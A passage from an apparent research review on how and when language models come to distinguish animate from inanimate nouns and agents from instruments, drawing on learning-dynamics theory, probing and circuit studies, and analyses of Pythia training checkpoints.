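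The training task also matters. Huebner and Willits trained a version of word2vec on the same child-directed speech as their recurrent networks. Word similarities correlated at 0.92 between the two kinds of recurrent network, but at only 0.25 between word2vec and the Elman-type network. In word2vec, the neighbours of "fish" included "swim" and "glub", while in the recurrent networks they were nearly all other animals. Predicting the next word favours groups of words that can replace one another, which should help a network separate animate words from inanimate ones. The topics that word2vec learns first may therefore come later in a language model.

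Even if a network learns grammar first, it can still learn broad distinctions among nouns before narrow ones. It could separate nouns from verbs, then people and animals from objects, and then women from dogs. Topics are more likely to disrupt that order because a single topic can include both animate and inanimate things.

Differences in word frequency alone can also make a network learn a fine distinction before a broad one. Zhao and Thrampoulidis worked out a case in which only one word can follow each context, and half the words have R times as many contexts as the rest. The modes that distinguish common words from one another have strength √R, the mode that separates common words from rare ones has strength √((R + 1)/2), and the modes that distinguish rare words from one another have strength 1. When R is 10, these strengths are 3.2, 2.3 and 1. If the common words all named people and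 the rare ones all named tools, a network would distinguish "woman" from "man" before it separated people from tools. In real text, many words can follow a context, and the contexts shared by words for people would strengthen the contrast between people and tools. Zhao and Thrampoulidis also show that giving less weight to the common words' contexts can make all the modes equally strong, so that the network learns them at the same time.

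### How to find animacy's rank in a corpus

Researchers could measure the rank of animacy in a corpus without training a network. Karkada and colleagues report that building and factorising their table for 10,000 words takes about 10 minutes on one modest graphics card. Researchers would also need a list of nouns labelled as animate or inanimate. Huebner and Willits's categories would be a good start, with 32 words for family members and 72 for mammals as animate nouns, and 28 for tools and 34 for vehicles as inanimate ones.

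For each mode, let g be the average position of the animate nouns minus the average position of the inanimate ones. Once the model has learned the first K modes, the squared distance between the average vectors of the two groups is

D = λ₁g₁² + λ₂g₂² + … + λ_K g_K²

Suppose that only three modes separate the groups, with strengths of 9, 4 and 1 and gaps of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. They contribute 0.36, 0.36 and 0.25 to the contrast. The contrast would reach 37 per cent of its final size once the model had learned the strongest mode, and 74 per cent once it had also learned the middle one. Ignoring the logarithm, the model would take 2.25 times as long to learn the middle mode as the strongest, and nine times as long to learn the weakest. The split would therefore appear to happen much earlier with a threshold of 30 per cent than with one of 80 per cent.

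Animate and inanimate nouns could overlap a lot even if the gap between their averages is large, so the researcher should also check how many nouns lie on the correct side of each mode. Shuffling the labels would show how large a gap arises by chance. Choosing animate and inanimate nouns of similar frequency would keep the researcher from mistaking a mode for common words for an animacy mode.

Repeating the calculation for people versus animals, and for tools versus other objects, would show whether the broad contrast comes first. The calculation would also be worth repeating on Zhao and Thrampoulidis's table, which is closer to what a language model learns from. Neither they nor Karkada and colleagues report testing animacy this way, so its rank in ordinary text is still unknown.

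### When the direction becomes the same across contexts

If animacy is spread over modes that also carry topics, the direction from inanimate to animate may vary by topic. In the space of hidden states, the direction from "hammer" to "carpenter" might differ from the direction from "spoon" to "cook". Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, derived exact solutions for how two such directions align during training. They measure alignment by the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

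Their simplest model is a linear network that learns about two binary concepts, such as animacy and topic. One mode separates the carpenter and the cook from the hammer and the spoon. Another, the interaction mode, groups the carpenter with the spoon and the cook with the hammer, and only this mode can pull the two directions apart. If ν is the strength of the interaction mode divided by that of the animacy mode, the final alignment is

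(1 − √(ν_in ν_out)) / (1 + √(ν_in ν_out))

where ν_in describes the inputs and ν_out the outputs the network has to produce. If both are 0.25, the final alignment is 0.6. If either is 0, the directions end up parallel.

During training, the alignment can rise well above its final value. If the starting weights are small and the signal is stronger than the interaction, the animacy mode grows faster at first, and the directions quickly become almost parallel. They stay that way for a time proportional to the logarithm of 1 over the starting scale. The interaction mode then catches up, and the alignment falls to its final value.

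The alignment depends on the ratio between the two modes, so it can approach 1 while both are still too small to affect the output much. A network could therefore have a consistent direction for animacy long before its predictions depend on it. This would resemble the silent early phase that Martin and colleagues described for linear networks.

The solutions assume that the readout is always optimal for the current hidden states and that the data are symmetrical in both concepts. Yang and colleagues tested their predictions about alignment in small image networks, using shape and colour as the two concepts rather than animacy. They found that larger starting weights lowered the peak, as predicted. They note that predicting the next word is noisy because the same context can continue in many ways, so ν_out may be well above 0 in a language model. Strong structure in the inputs could compensate.

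Alignment affects how well a probe works on new words. Suppose a researcher trains an animacy probe on workshop nouns and tests it on kitchen nouns, where the animate and inanimate averages are four standard deviations apart. By Yang and colleagues' approximation, the probe gets about 2 per cent of the kitchen nouns wrong if the alignment is 1, and about 12 per cent if it is 0.6. The probe's accuracy could therefore peak partway through training and then decline if alignment falls, even while the network still separates cooks from spoons just as clearly.

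## Whether agent versus tool is a category or a role

A network that has learned animacy can sort carpenters and cooks from hammers and spoons. Whether this counts as separating agents from tools depends on whether "agent" and "tool" are categories or roles.

The contrast between agent and tool could be between kinds of noun. Carpenters usually act and people usually use hammers, regardless of the sentence. A single fixed vector for each word can encode this, so the theory of modes applies directly. Or the contrast could be between roles in an event, in which case the same noun can be an agent in one sentence and a tool in another. The guard is the agent in "The guard hit the thief" but a tool in "The guard was used as a shield". The fixed vector for "guard" is the same in both sentences, so the network has to compute the guard's role from the other words.

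### Thematic roles

In "The carpenter broke the window with the hammer", the carpenter is the agent and the window is the patient. The hammer has a third thematic role, the instrument, which is the thing the agent uses.

Roles don't match grammatical positions. The subject is the agent in "The tiger punched the panther", an example from *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025), but it is the patient in "The tiger was punched by the panther". In "The hammer broke the window", the subject is an instrument, on the usual analysis, because a hammer doesn't move on its own. Prepositions are ambiguous too. Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2025) point out in *Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs* that "with" can introduce an instrument ("with the truck") or a companion ("with Mary").

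The boundary between agent and instrument is also a matter of degree. A hammer that breaks a window can have three of Dowty's five properties of a typical agent, as many as a storm. A guard used as a shield is sentient but doesn't take part by choice. Spaulding, Ahmed and Martin (2025), in *On the Role of Semantic Proto-roles in Semantic Analysis*, use a graded theory like this to test language models on agency.

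### What each reading predicts

If agent versus tool is a contrast between kinds, a network can learn it as one or more modes of word statistics. The network should then learn it at the same time as animacy, or later if it also has to separate tools from stones. Word statistics also reflect roles, because a noun that is nearly always an agent occurs in the contexts where agents occur. But the resulting vector encodes only the noun's tendency to be an agent, not its role in a particular sentence. *Syntax and Semantics Meet in the "Middle"* (2023) tests the two separately. One experiment tests whether a model treats "author" as a likelier agent than "passage" when neither word is in a sentence. Another tests whether the model can disregard that tendency when a sentence makes the role clear.

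Roles themselves don't form a mode of this kind. If "doctor" and "lawyer" are each the agent half the time, a table with one row per word contains no difference in role between them. Roles cut across the tree of categories even more than the bright colour that Saxe and colleagues gave their canary and rose, because a word's role can change from one sentence to the next, whereas an item's colour is fixed.

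A role also depends on a combination of cues that a network can't find by adding them up. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) uses four sentences that show why:

| | "Doctor" comes first | "Doctor" comes second |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor is the agent | The doctor treated the lawyer. | The lawyer was treated by the doctor. |
| Doctor is the patient | The doctor was treated by the lawyer. | The lawyer treated the doctor. |

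Let p be +1 if "doctor" comes first and −1 if it comes second, and let v be +1 for an active sentence and −1 for a passive one. The doctor is the agent whenever p × v is +1. Now suppose a network only adds the cues:

score = a·p + b·v + c

The scores of the two agent sentences, a + b + c and −a − b + c, add up to 2c. So do the scores of the two patient sentences, a − b + c and −a + b + c. A correct network would need the first total to be positive and the second negative, which is impossible because they are equal. The network therefore has to multiply the cues or do something equivalent.

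A network should probably learn the role contrast later than the kind contrast. This is an inference from the theory rather than one of its results, because the exact solutions cover only linear networks and give no learning time for roles. Kinds also help to determine roles, which is another reason to expect this order. For example, a network can't determine whether "with" introduces a tool or a companion without information about the noun that follows.

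A network might learn that the first noun is the agent before it learns animacy, because English agents usually come before patients and almost every sentence gives it practice with word order. This crude rule would be right most of the time, but the network's errors on passives and other less common constructions would show that it hadn't learned roles.

To distinguish the two readings, an experiment needs people and things in both roles:

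| | Agent | Instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Person | The guard hit the thief. | The thief used the guard as a shield. |
| Thing | The robot hit the thief. | The guard hit the thief with the baton. |

A network that represents only kinds would treat the guard the same way in every sentence. One that represents roles would group the guard with the robot when either hits somebody, and with the baton when the thief uses the guard as a shield. Researchers could test the same sentences at successive checkpoints to see whether grouping by role emerges after grouping by kind.

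### Things that behave like people

Hanna and colleagues tested whether language models treat animacy as a fixed property of a noun. They began with ordinary sentence pairs such as "Naomi had cleaned a fork" and "That book had cleaned a fork". The ten models, from the smallest GPT-2 to a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters, gave the acceptable sentence the higher probability more than 80 per cent of the time. Some did better than people, who chose it about 87 per cent of the time. In a follow-up, *Animate, or Inanimate, That is the Question for Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-4 also did better than people on such pairs. But a model could pass this test even if it treated each noun's animacy as fixed.

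Hanna and colleagues then used stories in which objects behave like people. In one, a nurse consoles an oar that has been in a boating accident. They measured surprisal, which is essentially the loss on a single word. At first mention, "oar" was much more surprising than "sailor" in the same story. By the third mention, the surprisal of the two words was close, and in the largest models the difference was no longer statistically significant.

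Repetition alone could make "oar" less surprising, so another test used a different set of stories and measured surprisal at an adjective. After a story about a talking diamond, for example, the test compared the probabilities a model gave to "foolish", which suits the character, and "valuable", which suits ordinary diamonds. Large models gave the adjective that suited the character a higher probability in over 90 per cent of the stories.

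The models' predictions might still have reflected the general tone of the story rather than the diamond itself. Hanna and colleagues therefore wrote 10,000 short openings with a single clue that the object was animate, such as "The chair spoke and began to". They compared the model's probabilities for the next word with those after "The chair began to" and after the same words about a person. In every model, adding the verb moved the probabilities closer to those for a person. The effect varied widely between sentences. "The kilt commented and started to" led to words such as "walk" and "laugh", but "The telephone sighed and began to" still led to "ring". Verbs for mental acts had a somewhat larger effect than verbs for physical ones.

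A model that relied only on a fixed vector for each noun couldn't do this. But the result doesn't show that the models compute roles. A talking chair has become a person-like thing, and it remains one even when it is the patient, as when somebody sits on it in the next sentence. A model might also rely on the verb alone, since whatever speaks can probably laugh.

### Intentional agents and inanimate causes

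The sentences that Punzo and colleagues used come closer to testing roles, because each is a passive sentence that stops just before naming whoever or whatever caused the event. The final set had 9,532 pairs like "The victim was examined by the", which should end with a person, and "The victim was blinded by the", which should end with an inanimate cause.

The four models (GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3) got 45 to 50 per cent of the pairs right. Guessing would get 25 per cent, because both halves of a pair have to be right. The test may underestimate how sensitive the models are to the contrast. A model that favours inanimate nouns slightly after "examined" and strongly after "blinded" fails the pair even though it responds to the difference.

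Punzo and colleagues then looked for a circuit, a subset of the connections between a network's components that produces a particular behaviour. They gave the model the "blinded" sentence, replaced the signals on selected connections with those from the "examined" sentence, and measured how much of the difference between the two outputs this restored. Qwen 3 needed 1.74 per cent of its connections to restore at least 85 per cent of the difference. The other models needed 7 to 13 per cent, which is more than researchers have found for tasks such as naming a country's capital. Disabling the 20 most important connections in these circuits removed almost all of the effect in every model, while disabling other sets of 20 did no comparable damage.

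The circuits transferred only partly to other tests of animacy. When the sentences changed but the nouns stayed the same, the circuits from GPT-2 and Llama scored over 90 per cent, while Qwen's fell to 33. When only the nouns changed, to names, all four scored between 69 and 89 per cent. When both changed, they scored between 5 and 52 per cent, although the complete models still scored 84 to 94. Finding when one such circuit formed during training would therefore not show when the model learned to distinguish animacy in general.

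These experiments compare intentional agents with inanimate causes, not with instruments specifically. The inanimate nouns include events, states and substances as well as artefacts, and a cause such as a storm that floods a bridge is not an instrument.

The models may not need to combine many words to pass, either. Punzo and colleagues found that verbs that call for a person and verbs that call for an inanimate cause already have clearly different vectors when they enter the first layer, before the model has combined any words. A network could learn this contrast between kinds of verb from the same sort of statistics that separate kinds of noun. It would then only have to carry the information forward to the gap after "by the".

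### Who did what to whom

If both participants are people, animacy can't show which one is the agent. Denning and colleagues wrote 94 such sentences, including "The lawyer saved the author", and compared each with a passive version that has the same meaning ("The author was saved by the lawyer") and a reversed version ("The author saved the lawyer"). In all four models tested (BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon), the original sentence's vector was closer to the reversed version's than to the passive's. Syntax therefore affected the distances more than roles did. But when 120 people rated how similar such sentences were, they rated the passive version as closer.

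Roles could still be readable from the hidden states even if they contribute little to the distances. In a second experiment, Denning and colleagues wrote 1,200 sentences in 12 constructions, including "It was the milk that the man gave the woman". They trained a linear classifier on hidden states to decide whether two sentences had the same agent and patient, and tested it on constructions it hadn't been trained on. Most of the scores were below 60 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The best layer, in GPT-2, did somewhat better on average, but its accuracy ranged from 32 to 99.5 per cent depending on the constructions, so the classifier had not found a general code for roles.

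Attention heads gave better results. A head assigns weights that determine how much information each word receives from each of the others. A classifier using the weights of the best head in BERT got 79 per cent of the pairs right, compared with about 70 per cent for people, based on their similarity ratings. For the verb, this head assigned more weight to the agent than to the patient in most constructions, regardless of their positions in the sentence. The result fits the argument that roles require multiplication, because a head computes its weights from products of vectors at two positions.

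Denning and colleagues could test heads only in BERT, because the method needed a model in which every word can attend to both earlier and later words. They also didn't disable the head to see whether BERT's predictions depend on it.

A model can nevertheless name the right agent. For the four sentences about the doctor and the lawyer, *A Bag of Concepts?* reports the log of the ratio of the model's probability of naming "doctor" as the agent to its probability of naming "lawyer", so positive scores favour "doctor". The scores were 8.75 and 8.37 when the doctor was the agent, and −1.00 and −2.38 when the doctor was the patient. They differed far more between roles than within each role, so the answer depended mainly on role and not on word order. The verb may partly explain why the patient scores are only slightly below zero, since doctors treat people more often than lawyers do, and a fixed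 leaning towards "doctor" would raise all four scores.

### Roles in very small models

In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) asked how much a model learns about roles from predicting text. They trained four models on about 103 million tokens of Wikipedia. The models had between 0.4 and 57 million parameters, excluding the word vectors. To test them, the researchers had each model mark the words in a sentence that answered a question such as "Who took a walk?"

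The table shows the percentage overlap between the marked words and the correct answer. The main layers keep their random weights in the "untrained" condition and their pretrained weights in the "frozen" condition. In both, the word vectors and a simple output layer adapt to the questions. In the last condition, the whole pretrained network adapts.

| Parameters | Untrained | Frozen | Whole network adapts |
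|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 24.2 | 36.4 | 44.6 |
| 3.2 million | 25.3 | 39.6 | 53.3 |
| 18.9 million | 25.5 | 43.6 | 63.8 |
| 56.7 million | 26.1 | 44.7 | 65.8 |

Pretraining added between 12 and 19 points. Changes to the word vectors might have contributed to the scores, so Griffiths and Musolesi also ran a stricter test in which they trained only the output layer and the vector of one separator symbol. In this test, the benefit of pretraining was statistically significant only in the two larger models.

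Some of the benefit could come from recognizing kinds of noun. The questions are about ordinary sentences, and a model can often answer a "who" question by finding the only person mentioned. Denning and colleagues avoided natural text for this reason.

Griffiths and Musolesi also identified neurons that responded selectively to agents. They set these neurons' weights to zero before training the models on the questions. This lowered the score on questions about agents by 2.9 and 1.9 points in the two smaller models, but raised it by 1.9 and 14.4 points in the two larger ones. These figures come from single training runs, though repeated runs with GPT-2 and Pythia models showed a similar change with size. If the pattern holds, neurons that respond to agents don't necessarily help a model identify agents.

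### What changes over training

Comparing models of different sizes can't show when agents separate from objects during training, because a large model is not a later stage of a small one. *Pretrained Language Model Embryology* (2020) and a study by Aljaafari and colleagues do follow models through pretraining.

| Study | What it tests | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Hanna and colleagues | Objects described as animate | Finished models of several sizes |
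| Punzo and colleagues | Persons and inanimate causes | Finished models |
| Denning and colleagues | Agents and patients | Finished models |
| Griffiths and Musolesi | Several roles, including agent | Untrained and pretrained models of four sizes |
| *Pretrained Language Model Embryology* | Semantic roles in general | Steps of pretraining |
| Aljaafari and colleagues | Eight roles, including instrument but not agent | Steps of pretraining in three sizes |

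*Pretrained Language Model Embryology* tracks ALBERT, a relative of BERT, with probes for semantic roles and for three other properties, including parts of speech. All four scores followed similar curves, which is evidence against a long delay between learning grammar and learning roles. The role score peaked at around 150,000 steps and then fell slightly. But a combined score for all roles can rise because of easy sentences, and none of the probes tested animacy, so the study can't show whether ALBERT learns kinds of things before it learns their roles.

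Aljaafari and colleagues used pairs of sentence openings such as "The courier delivered the package to the", which calls for a goal such as "office", and "The courier delivered the package with the", which calls for an instrument such as "truck". At each checkpoint of three Pythia models, they extracted the circuit for a role and tested whether the model's performance depended on it. By their criterion, the billion-parameter model depended on its instrument circuit from step 32, its location circuit from step 128 and its time circuit from step 512. The circuit for the beneficiary, the person someone does something for, never met the criterion.

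Step 32 would be very early for a model to learn a role, but the date may be wrong. The same criterion gives step 0 for the goal role in this model and for the instrument role in the smallest model. A model has learned nothing at step 0, so the criterion must sometimes detect something other than learning.

A network can also easily pass the instrument test without representing roles. The correct answers are mostly tools, such as "hammer" and "knife", so it only has to learn that names of tools often follow "with the". Aljaafari and colleagues found that rewording the cue made little difference to the finished circuit, which suggests that the model hadn't memorised one phrase, but it could still have learned that several phrases precede the same kind of noun.

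The study found no sharp transition either. For example, the confidence interval for when the location circuit changed course ran from step 128 to step 10,000. Every sentence had its agent as the subject, so the study never compared agents with instruments. None of these studies identifies a point in training when the two roles split.

Distinctions that depend on several words can emerge early in training. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) reports that in a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, a probe could read subject-verb agreement almost perfectly at step 512, when the model's own predictions were still no better than chance. The predictions had improved by step 1,000, the next checkpoint in the study. Agreement is a matter of grammar, not of who did what, but if roles develop in the same way, a probe would detect them before the model's output depended on them.

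## When the distinction appears in language model checkpoints

The closest existing evidence on kinds of noun comes from *Learning to Read Out* (October 2026), the study that also found early signs of subject-verb agreement in Pythia. Matteo He and colleagues tested when a Pythia model's readout begins to distinguish categories of word, such as nouns for animals. In the smaller of the two models they tested this way, every category became detectable within the first 1 per cent of training.

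### Word categories in the readout

The readout scores each token by the dot product of the final hidden state and that token's row of weights. If the rows for "dog", "horse" and "wolf" share a direction, a hidden state that points the same way raises all three scores. These rows correspond to the word vectors in Zhao and Thrampoulidis's theory, so they are a natural place to check its predictions. Because a row is the same in every sentence, it can reflect a word's animacy but not its role in a particular sentence.

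WordNet sorts its word meanings into 45 broad files, such as animals, artefacts and verbs of motion. He et al. assigned a word to a file only if at least 60 per cent of its meanings were in that file, which excluded words like "chicken" (a bird, a food and a coward). They kept only words that are a single token in Pythia, and they counted "dog" and "Dog" separately. They dropped ten files that had fewer than 20 usable tokens, which left 35 categories.

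At each of 32 checkpoints, the researchers trained one linear probe per category to separate its rows from the roughly 50,000 others. They trained each probe on two-thirds of the rows and tested it on the rest. A category of 100 tokens makes up 0.2 per cent of the vocabulary, so a probe that always answered "no" would be right 99.8 per cent of the time. They therefore used balanced accuracy, the average of the share of members that the probe accepts and the share of non-members that it rejects, which gives a probe that always answers "no" a score of 50 per cent.

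A category's onset was the first checkpoint at which balanced accuracy reached 55 per cent, was at least 5 points higher than before training, and stayed that high for the next two checkpoints. This threshold is low compared with the median accuracy of 87 per cent at the end of training, so onset marks when a category first becomes reliably detectable.

Each training step in Pythia uses about 2.1 million tokens of text, and the whole run takes 143,000 steps, or about 300 billion tokens.

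| Model | Range of onsets | Median onset |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Steps 128 to 1000 (0.27 to 2.1 billion tokens) | Step 256 (0.54 billion) |
| Pythia-1B | Steps 128 to 2000 (0.27 to 4.2 billion tokens) | Step 512 (1.07 billion) |

In Pythia-160M, 19 of the 35 onsets were at step 256. For 33 categories, the largest gain between neighbouring checkpoints came between steps 128 and 1000. That range covers only 3 of the 31 gaps between checkpoints, so we would expect about 3 or 4 categories to have their largest gain there by chance.

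Readout rows also reflect how common a word is and how it is written. If most animal words are rare, a probe might identify them by their rarity. Three controls tested for this. The first trained a probe only on incidental facts, including frequency, length and capital letters. The second replaced each category with random tokens that matched it on these facts, and the third shuffled the category labels among similar tokens. From step 512 onward, the median accuracy for the real categories was higher than that of the probe trained on incidental facts. By then, 33 of the 35 categories also scored above nearly all their random and shuffled versions, and by step 1000 all of them did. Step 512 is therefore a safer estimate of when a typical category appears than step 256, when word frequency might still explain some of the accuracy.

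A probe could also succeed by learning that "dog" is an animal and then recognising "Dog" in the test. Over a third of the category members in the test set had another form of the same word in the training set. When the researchers kept all forms of a word in the same set, the median onset remained at step 256, and 34 categories still passed the threshold by step 1000. The exception was nouns for relations, which had only 14 different words and never rose above chance. The researchers didn't run the three controls for incidental facts on Pythia-1B, so its dates are less certain.

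### People, animals and artefacts

The 35 categories include WordNet's separate files for people, animals and artefacts, so each of these became detectable in Pythia-160M by step 1000. The study doesn't give their onsets as numbers, and it shows the accuracy of individual categories only as colours in a heat map. The inventory of the accompanying data release, *Parameter-trajectory crosscoders for vocabulary readout evolution*, doesn't list the onsets either.

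Even exact onset steps for each category might not show the order. The study used only four checkpoints from step 128 to step 1000, so 35 categories share four possible onset steps. If people, animals and artefacts were all among the 19 categories with an onset at step 256, any of them could have come first.

A more serious problem is that each probe compares one category with the whole vocabulary, which is mostly verbs, names, punctuation and fragments of words. Suppose a tenth of the tokens are nouns and the animal probe classifies every noun as an animal. It would accept all the animals and reject about 90 per cent of everything else, for a balanced accuracy of about 95 per cent, even though it couldn't tell a dog from a hammer. Training does push the probe to reject words like "hammer", but they make up so little of the vocabulary that accepting them barely lowers its score. An early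 onset for animals could therefore mean only that the readout has begun to separate nouns from other tokens.

The probes don't isolate tools either, because WordNet's file for artefacts also includes clothes and buildings. The study has no probe for the broader category of inanimate things, which would include both hammers and stones.

A direct test would use only nouns, in groups of similar size and word frequency. One probe would separate people and animals from objects, another people from animals, and a third tools from other objects. He and colleagues didn't make these comparisons, and neither did the other checkpoint studies below. Their results make it likely that Pythia's readout carries some information about kinds of noun by 1 or 2 billion tokens, but not that it separates animate from inanimate things before it makes finer distinctions. (The hidden states may distinguish the categories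 even earlier, because the readout lags behind them at the start of training.)

### Two studies with later dates

Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, put the growth of concepts much later. They gave 26,074 exam questions to Pythia-12B at 25 checkpoints and analysed the hidden state at the end of each question with a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a dictionary of directions, called features, and reconstructs each hidden state from a few of them. Theirs had 512 features, and each question could activate only one. A language model named each feature after the questions that activated it, and the researchers kept the features whose names best predicted which other questions would activate them.

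Fewer than 3 per cent of these features were active during the first 1000 steps. The share then changed as follows:

| Training steps | Tokens by the end of the period | Change in the share of active features |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 to 5000 | 10 billion | +19.4 points |
| 10,000 to 20,000 | 42 billion | +17.5 points |
| 20,000 to 30,000 | 63 billion | −31.8 points |
| 30,000 to 40,000 | 84 billion | +55.9 points |

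By the end of training, over 99 per cent of the features were active. If noun categories were among these features, they would seem to form well after the dates from the readout.

The results are compatible, partly because the researchers fitted the features to the final checkpoint and then looked for them in earlier ones. If the hidden states for animate and inanimate nouns differed along one axis at step 1000 and along a perpendicular axis at the end, a feature fitted to the final checkpoint would measure only the second axis and show no difference at step 1000. A new probe trained at each checkpoint, like the ones for the readout, would find the earlier difference. The temporary fall of 31.8 points also suggests that the measure misses features that change direction, since a model is unlikely to lose so much knowledge and then regain it. Sawmya and colleagues suggest that features may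 have reorganised, although they also consider a temporary slowdown in learning.

Allowing only one feature per question probably also makes early features harder to find. A feature counts as active only if it responds more strongly than the other 511 to some question. Early in training, the hidden states for different questions may be so similar that the same few features respond most strongly to nearly all of them.

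The features also concern academic subjects, with names such as "Newton's Laws Applications", "Genetic Variation Source" and "Warranty Types in Law". A model could group "dog" with "horse" long before it could recognise a question about genetics. Features for physics and law were active from the first steps, when the weights were still almost random, so activity isn't a reliable sign of knowledge even for these subjects. The low figure for the first 1000 steps is therefore weak evidence against early noun categories.

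In *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026) also report that meaning develops late. They used cosine similarity to compare a word's vector at each checkpoint with its vector at the end of training. In Pythia, the vectors began to converge well after 1 billion tokens, and their similarity levelled off after 100 billion.

A vector's cosine with its final version measures whether it has reached its final direction, but a word can belong to a category before then. Suppose all the vectors rotated together by 90 degrees between a checkpoint and the end of training. Each checkpoint vector would have a cosine of 0 with its final version, but "woman" would already be as close to "dog" and as far from "hammer" as at the end. Nouns could therefore form animate and inanimate groups long before their vectors reach their final directions.

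The same study tested morphology, the forms that words take, by comparing the probabilities of right and wrong forms. After "I love", for example, the model should give "books" a higher probability than "book". In the Pythia models, the probability of the right form had begun to rise by the time they had trained on about 100 million tokens, or roughly step 50. It levelled off between 1 and 10 billion tokens, at 30 to 35 times the probability of the wrong form.

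Word forms thus seem to start improving before the readout distinguishes word categories. This agrees with Zhao and Thrampoulidis's finding that the strongest modes in their sample of children's stories were grammatical. But part of the gap may come from the measures, because the start of a rise in probability is easier to reach than a probe's threshold. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues describe work by Xu and colleagues in which features were noise at first and then formed clusters that separated, for example, verbs from nouns. Neither study tested whether animate nouns separate from inanimate ones.

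*Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2026), by Isabel Papadimitriou and Jacob Prince, provides more support for an early date. According to He and colleagues, Papadimitriou and Prince compared the arrangement of a model's word vectors, both at the input and in the rows of the readout, with measures of meaning, grammar and frequency over the course of training. This comparison covers the vocabulary as a whole, so the match with meaning could improve because words for food separate from words for war, while animate and inanimate nouns remain mixed.

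### Features that researchers can follow through training

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder fitted to several checkpoints at once. It learns one list of features but gives each feature a separate direction at every checkpoint. A feature for animal nouns could point in different directions at step 1000 and at the end of training, and still count as the same feature. This avoids the main weakness of a dictionary fitted only to the final checkpoint, which can miss a feature that had a different direction earlier in training.

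Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, applied crosscoders to the hidden states in the middle layer of Pythia-1B at checkpoints taken after 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens of training. Between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, the model's accuracy at choosing verbs that agree with their subjects rose from chance to over 90 per cent.

A feature's effect is the estimated change in the model's preference for the right verb if that feature were switched off. The table shows each checkpoint's share of the total effect for three features that respond to people.

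| What activates the feature | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| "man", including inside words such as "manned" | 52% | 1% | 46% |
| The singular noun "woman" | 55% | 10% | 34% |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" and "bloggers" | 2% | 68% | 30% |

At 1 billion tokens, the model's choice of verb depended partly on features for individual words, such as "woman". By 4 billion, it also depended on a feature for a whole class of human nouns. This looks like the reverse of progressive differentiation, in which broad categories are learned before narrow ones.

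But the table shows when a feature began to matter for verb agreement, not when it formed. The choice between "is" and "are" depends on whether the subject is singular or plural, not on whether it is human, so a feature for people could exist at 1 billion tokens without affecting it. "Woman" might matter early because its plural is irregular and isn't marked by a final "s". The dates also fit the results from probes on the same model's readout, where the median category passed the threshold at 1.07 billion tokens. The model could have formed a category of people by then and begun to use it for agreement by 4 billion.

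Results from two other models hint at what happens later. In OLMo-1B, features for plural nouns that name jobs or skills appeared as training continued, which could reflect finer distinctions among people. In BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model, a feature for bosses responded to words in five languages. It mattered about equally at 6 and 55 billion tokens and slightly less at 341 billion, so by 6 billion tokens the model had a concept of a kind of person that didn't depend on one word. Bayazit and colleagues suspect that this feature stood out because the noun was prominent in their test sentences, and they warn that naming features by hand is partly subjective. They ranked features by their effect on verb agreement, so their results would not include a feature that separated people from tools but didn't affect verbs.

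He and colleagues adapted the method to the readout. Their dictionary for Pythia-160M has 24,576 features, which together reconstruct every token's row at 32 checkpoints. It covers the whole vocabulary, whereas a crosscoder for hidden states covers only the words in its text sample. In a similar study by Xuyang Ge and colleagues, that sample was 800 million tokens. He and colleagues used the dictionary to find when the readout as a whole changes most, and the separate WordNet probes to find what its rows learn. The dictionaries are public and list each feature's tokens and its strength at each checkpoint, so one could search for features whose tokens mostly name people and animals, or mostly name tools, and compare when they grow.

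### The order of skills in different models

Most of this evidence comes from Pythia, and an order found there may not hold in other models. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) addressed this question for skills in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*. They propose an "implicit curriculum", in which different models acquire skills in a similar order although nobody arranges the training text in that order.

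The tests covered nine models from the Pythia, OLMo-2, OLMo-3 and LLM360 families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. Of the 91 tasks, 53 were simple, such as turning "run" into "running", and 38 combined simple ones, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". A skill counted as having emerged at the first checkpoint where the model's accuracy passed a fixed threshold.

The models learned to copy first. They then learned to do many simple operations on strings of letters, find facts in a passage and work out what a pronoun refers to. Logic and simple world knowledge followed, and multi-step arithmetic came later. The models usually learned combined tasks after their parts. With a threshold of 80 per cent, the rank correlation between the orders in which two models learned the tasks averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, where 1 means the same order.

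Whether skills emerge in a consistent order across models depends on how emergence is defined. The order was no longer consistent when Liu and colleagues dated each skill by the point where a model reached a given fraction of its own best score. With a fixed threshold, hard tasks are dated later, so the order may be consistent partly because the same tasks are hard for different models.

None of the tasks involves sorting nouns by animacy, and the checkpoints are too far apart to date an early distinction. The researchers sampled about 20 checkpoints per model from up to the first trillion tokens of training and report a spacing of roughly 20 billion tokens, though 20 checkpoints spread evenly over a full trillion would be 50 billion apart. In Pythia-160M, all 35 word categories became detectable before 3 billion tokens. If checkpoints are 20 billion tokens apart, a model could learn to separate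 people from objects, then people from animals, and then hammers from stones, all before the second checkpoint.

The tendency for combined tasks to emerge after their parts is still relevant to agency because a noun's kind helps determine its role. If roles work like the combined tasks, they should emerge after kinds. But the researchers built those tasks by chaining known operations, and nobody knows whether a model determines roles in separate steps like these.

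### Teaching a model invented categories

Saved checkpoints show what happened in one training run on one collection of text. To find out why a distinction formed when it did, researchers have to change the text. In November 2026, Mun, Sap and Elazar did this for invented categories in *LECAT*, and a test of animacy could follow the same design.

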